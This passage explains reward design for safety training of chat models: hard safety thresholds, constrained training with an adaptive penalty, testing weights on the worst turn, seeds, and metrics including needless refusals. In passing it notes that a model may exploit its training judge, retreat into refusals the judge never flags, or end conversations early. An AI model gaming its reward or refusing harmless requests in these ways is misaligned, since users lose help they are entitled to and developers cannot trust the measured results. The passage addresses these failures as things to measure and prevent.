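### Thresholds and constrained training

If no amount of usefulness should make up for an unsafe reply, a developer can use a hard threshold for safety. For example, the reward could be the conversation's average usefulness score if every safety score is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

This rule has three drawbacks. First, like the pass mark described earlier, it makes the reward very sensitive to small judging errors near the threshold. Second, the model learns nothing from groups in which every conversation fails. Third, a false alarm removes the whole reward, which would happen to 18% of flawless ten-turn conversations with the judge described above. The developer can fix the second problem by giving failed conversations a reward of m − 1, where m is the lowest safety score. These rewards are always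 negative, so every passing conversation still ranks above every failed one, and a mild failure ranks above a severe one.

Constrained training limits how often failures may happen. For example, the developer might maximise average usefulness while requiring that no more than 2% of conversations contain an unsafe reply. A common method is to subtract a penalty from the reward of every conversation that fails. After each update, the algorithm raises the penalty if the failure rate is above 2% and lowers it if the rate is below. If it changes the penalty by five times the difference, a failure rate of 6% raises the penalty by 5 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 0.2.

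An acceptable failure rate is easier to discuss than a value of λ, but the algorithm has to measure the actual failure rate accurately. If the judge wrongly flags 18% of flawless conversations, better replies can't bring the measured rate down to a target of 2%. The penalty would keep rising until the model found replies that the judge never flags, and these might be refusals.

Small batches also make the failure rate hard to measure. Hu and colleagues used batches of 320 conversations, five for each of 64 prompts. If 2% of conversations fail, a batch contains about six failures, and chance alone would often move the measured rate between about 1% and 3%. Averaging over several batches gives a steadier estimate, but the penalty then responds more slowly. Even a perfectly enforced limit on the overall rate doesn't guarantee that any particular conversation won't fail.

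### Testing several values

People's answers can suggest a λ, but only training with it shows what the model learns. In the closest existing test, an ablation by Hu and colleagues, removing the combination of minimum and average lowered the smaller model's multi-turn safety rate from 55.5% to 51.1% and its helpfulness rate from 70.2% to 65.9%. They don't specify which reward replaced it, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum or indicate a good λ.

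Before training, a developer can compute the advantages for a fixed set of scored conversations at several values of λ. If two values give almost the same advantages, training at both would waste compute. Reasonable starting values are 0, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which are closer together at the low end because many switching points lie below 0.4.

All runs should start from the same model and use the same prompts, judge and number of updates. Raising λ may also change the size of the updates, so the comparison needs a control. One option is to train on the plain average, multiplied by a constant so that its typical spread within a group matches that of the mix. If this works as well as λ = 0.5, the benefit came from larger updates, not from the extra weight on the worst turn.

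Each setting also needs several runs with different random seeds. Suppose the scores of runs that differ only in seed have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8, so chance could plausibly produce the ablation's 4.5-point gap. If each setting's score is averaged over five runs, the standard deviation of the difference falls to 1.3, and chance would be unlikely to explain the gap.

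The developer should report five results separately:

- the average turn score, which shows whether overall quality suffered;
- the worst-turn score, which shows how severe the remaining failures are;
- the share of conversations with any failure;
- the share of harmless requests that the model refused;
- the length of conversations, in case the model learned to stop early.

Measuring needless refusals requires separate test prompts, including harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. These prompts matter for Hu and colleagues' setup because their training rubric defines the ideal reply as a refusal with a safe alternative and has no level for simply answering a harmless question. If a higher λ reduces failures but increases needless refusals, the model may only have become more cautious.

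Rare failures need large tests. A developer needs about 1,500 conversations per setting to distinguish a failure rate of 5% from one of 3% by the usual statistical standards. People should check a sample of the conversations, and the judge should be different from the one used in training, because the model may have learned to exploit that one. *Catching One in Five* argues that developers should use a judge's measured error rate to correct the results they report. If a judge catches every failure but also flags 18% of flawless conversations, and it flags 20% of all conversations, the true failure rate is (0.20 − 0.18)/(1 − 0.18), or about 2.4%.

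Testing may not identify a single best λ. When Huang and colleagues varied the weight of a reward for leaving the rest of a picture unchanged, higher weights did more to preserve the rest of the picture but made the model worse at following instructions. They chose 0.3 as the best balance. A developer could set a limit before testing λ, such as at most one additional needless refusal per hundred harmless requests, and then choose the value with the fewest failures within that limit. The final figures should come from conversations that weren't used to choose λ, because tuning weights on the test set makes the results look better than they are.
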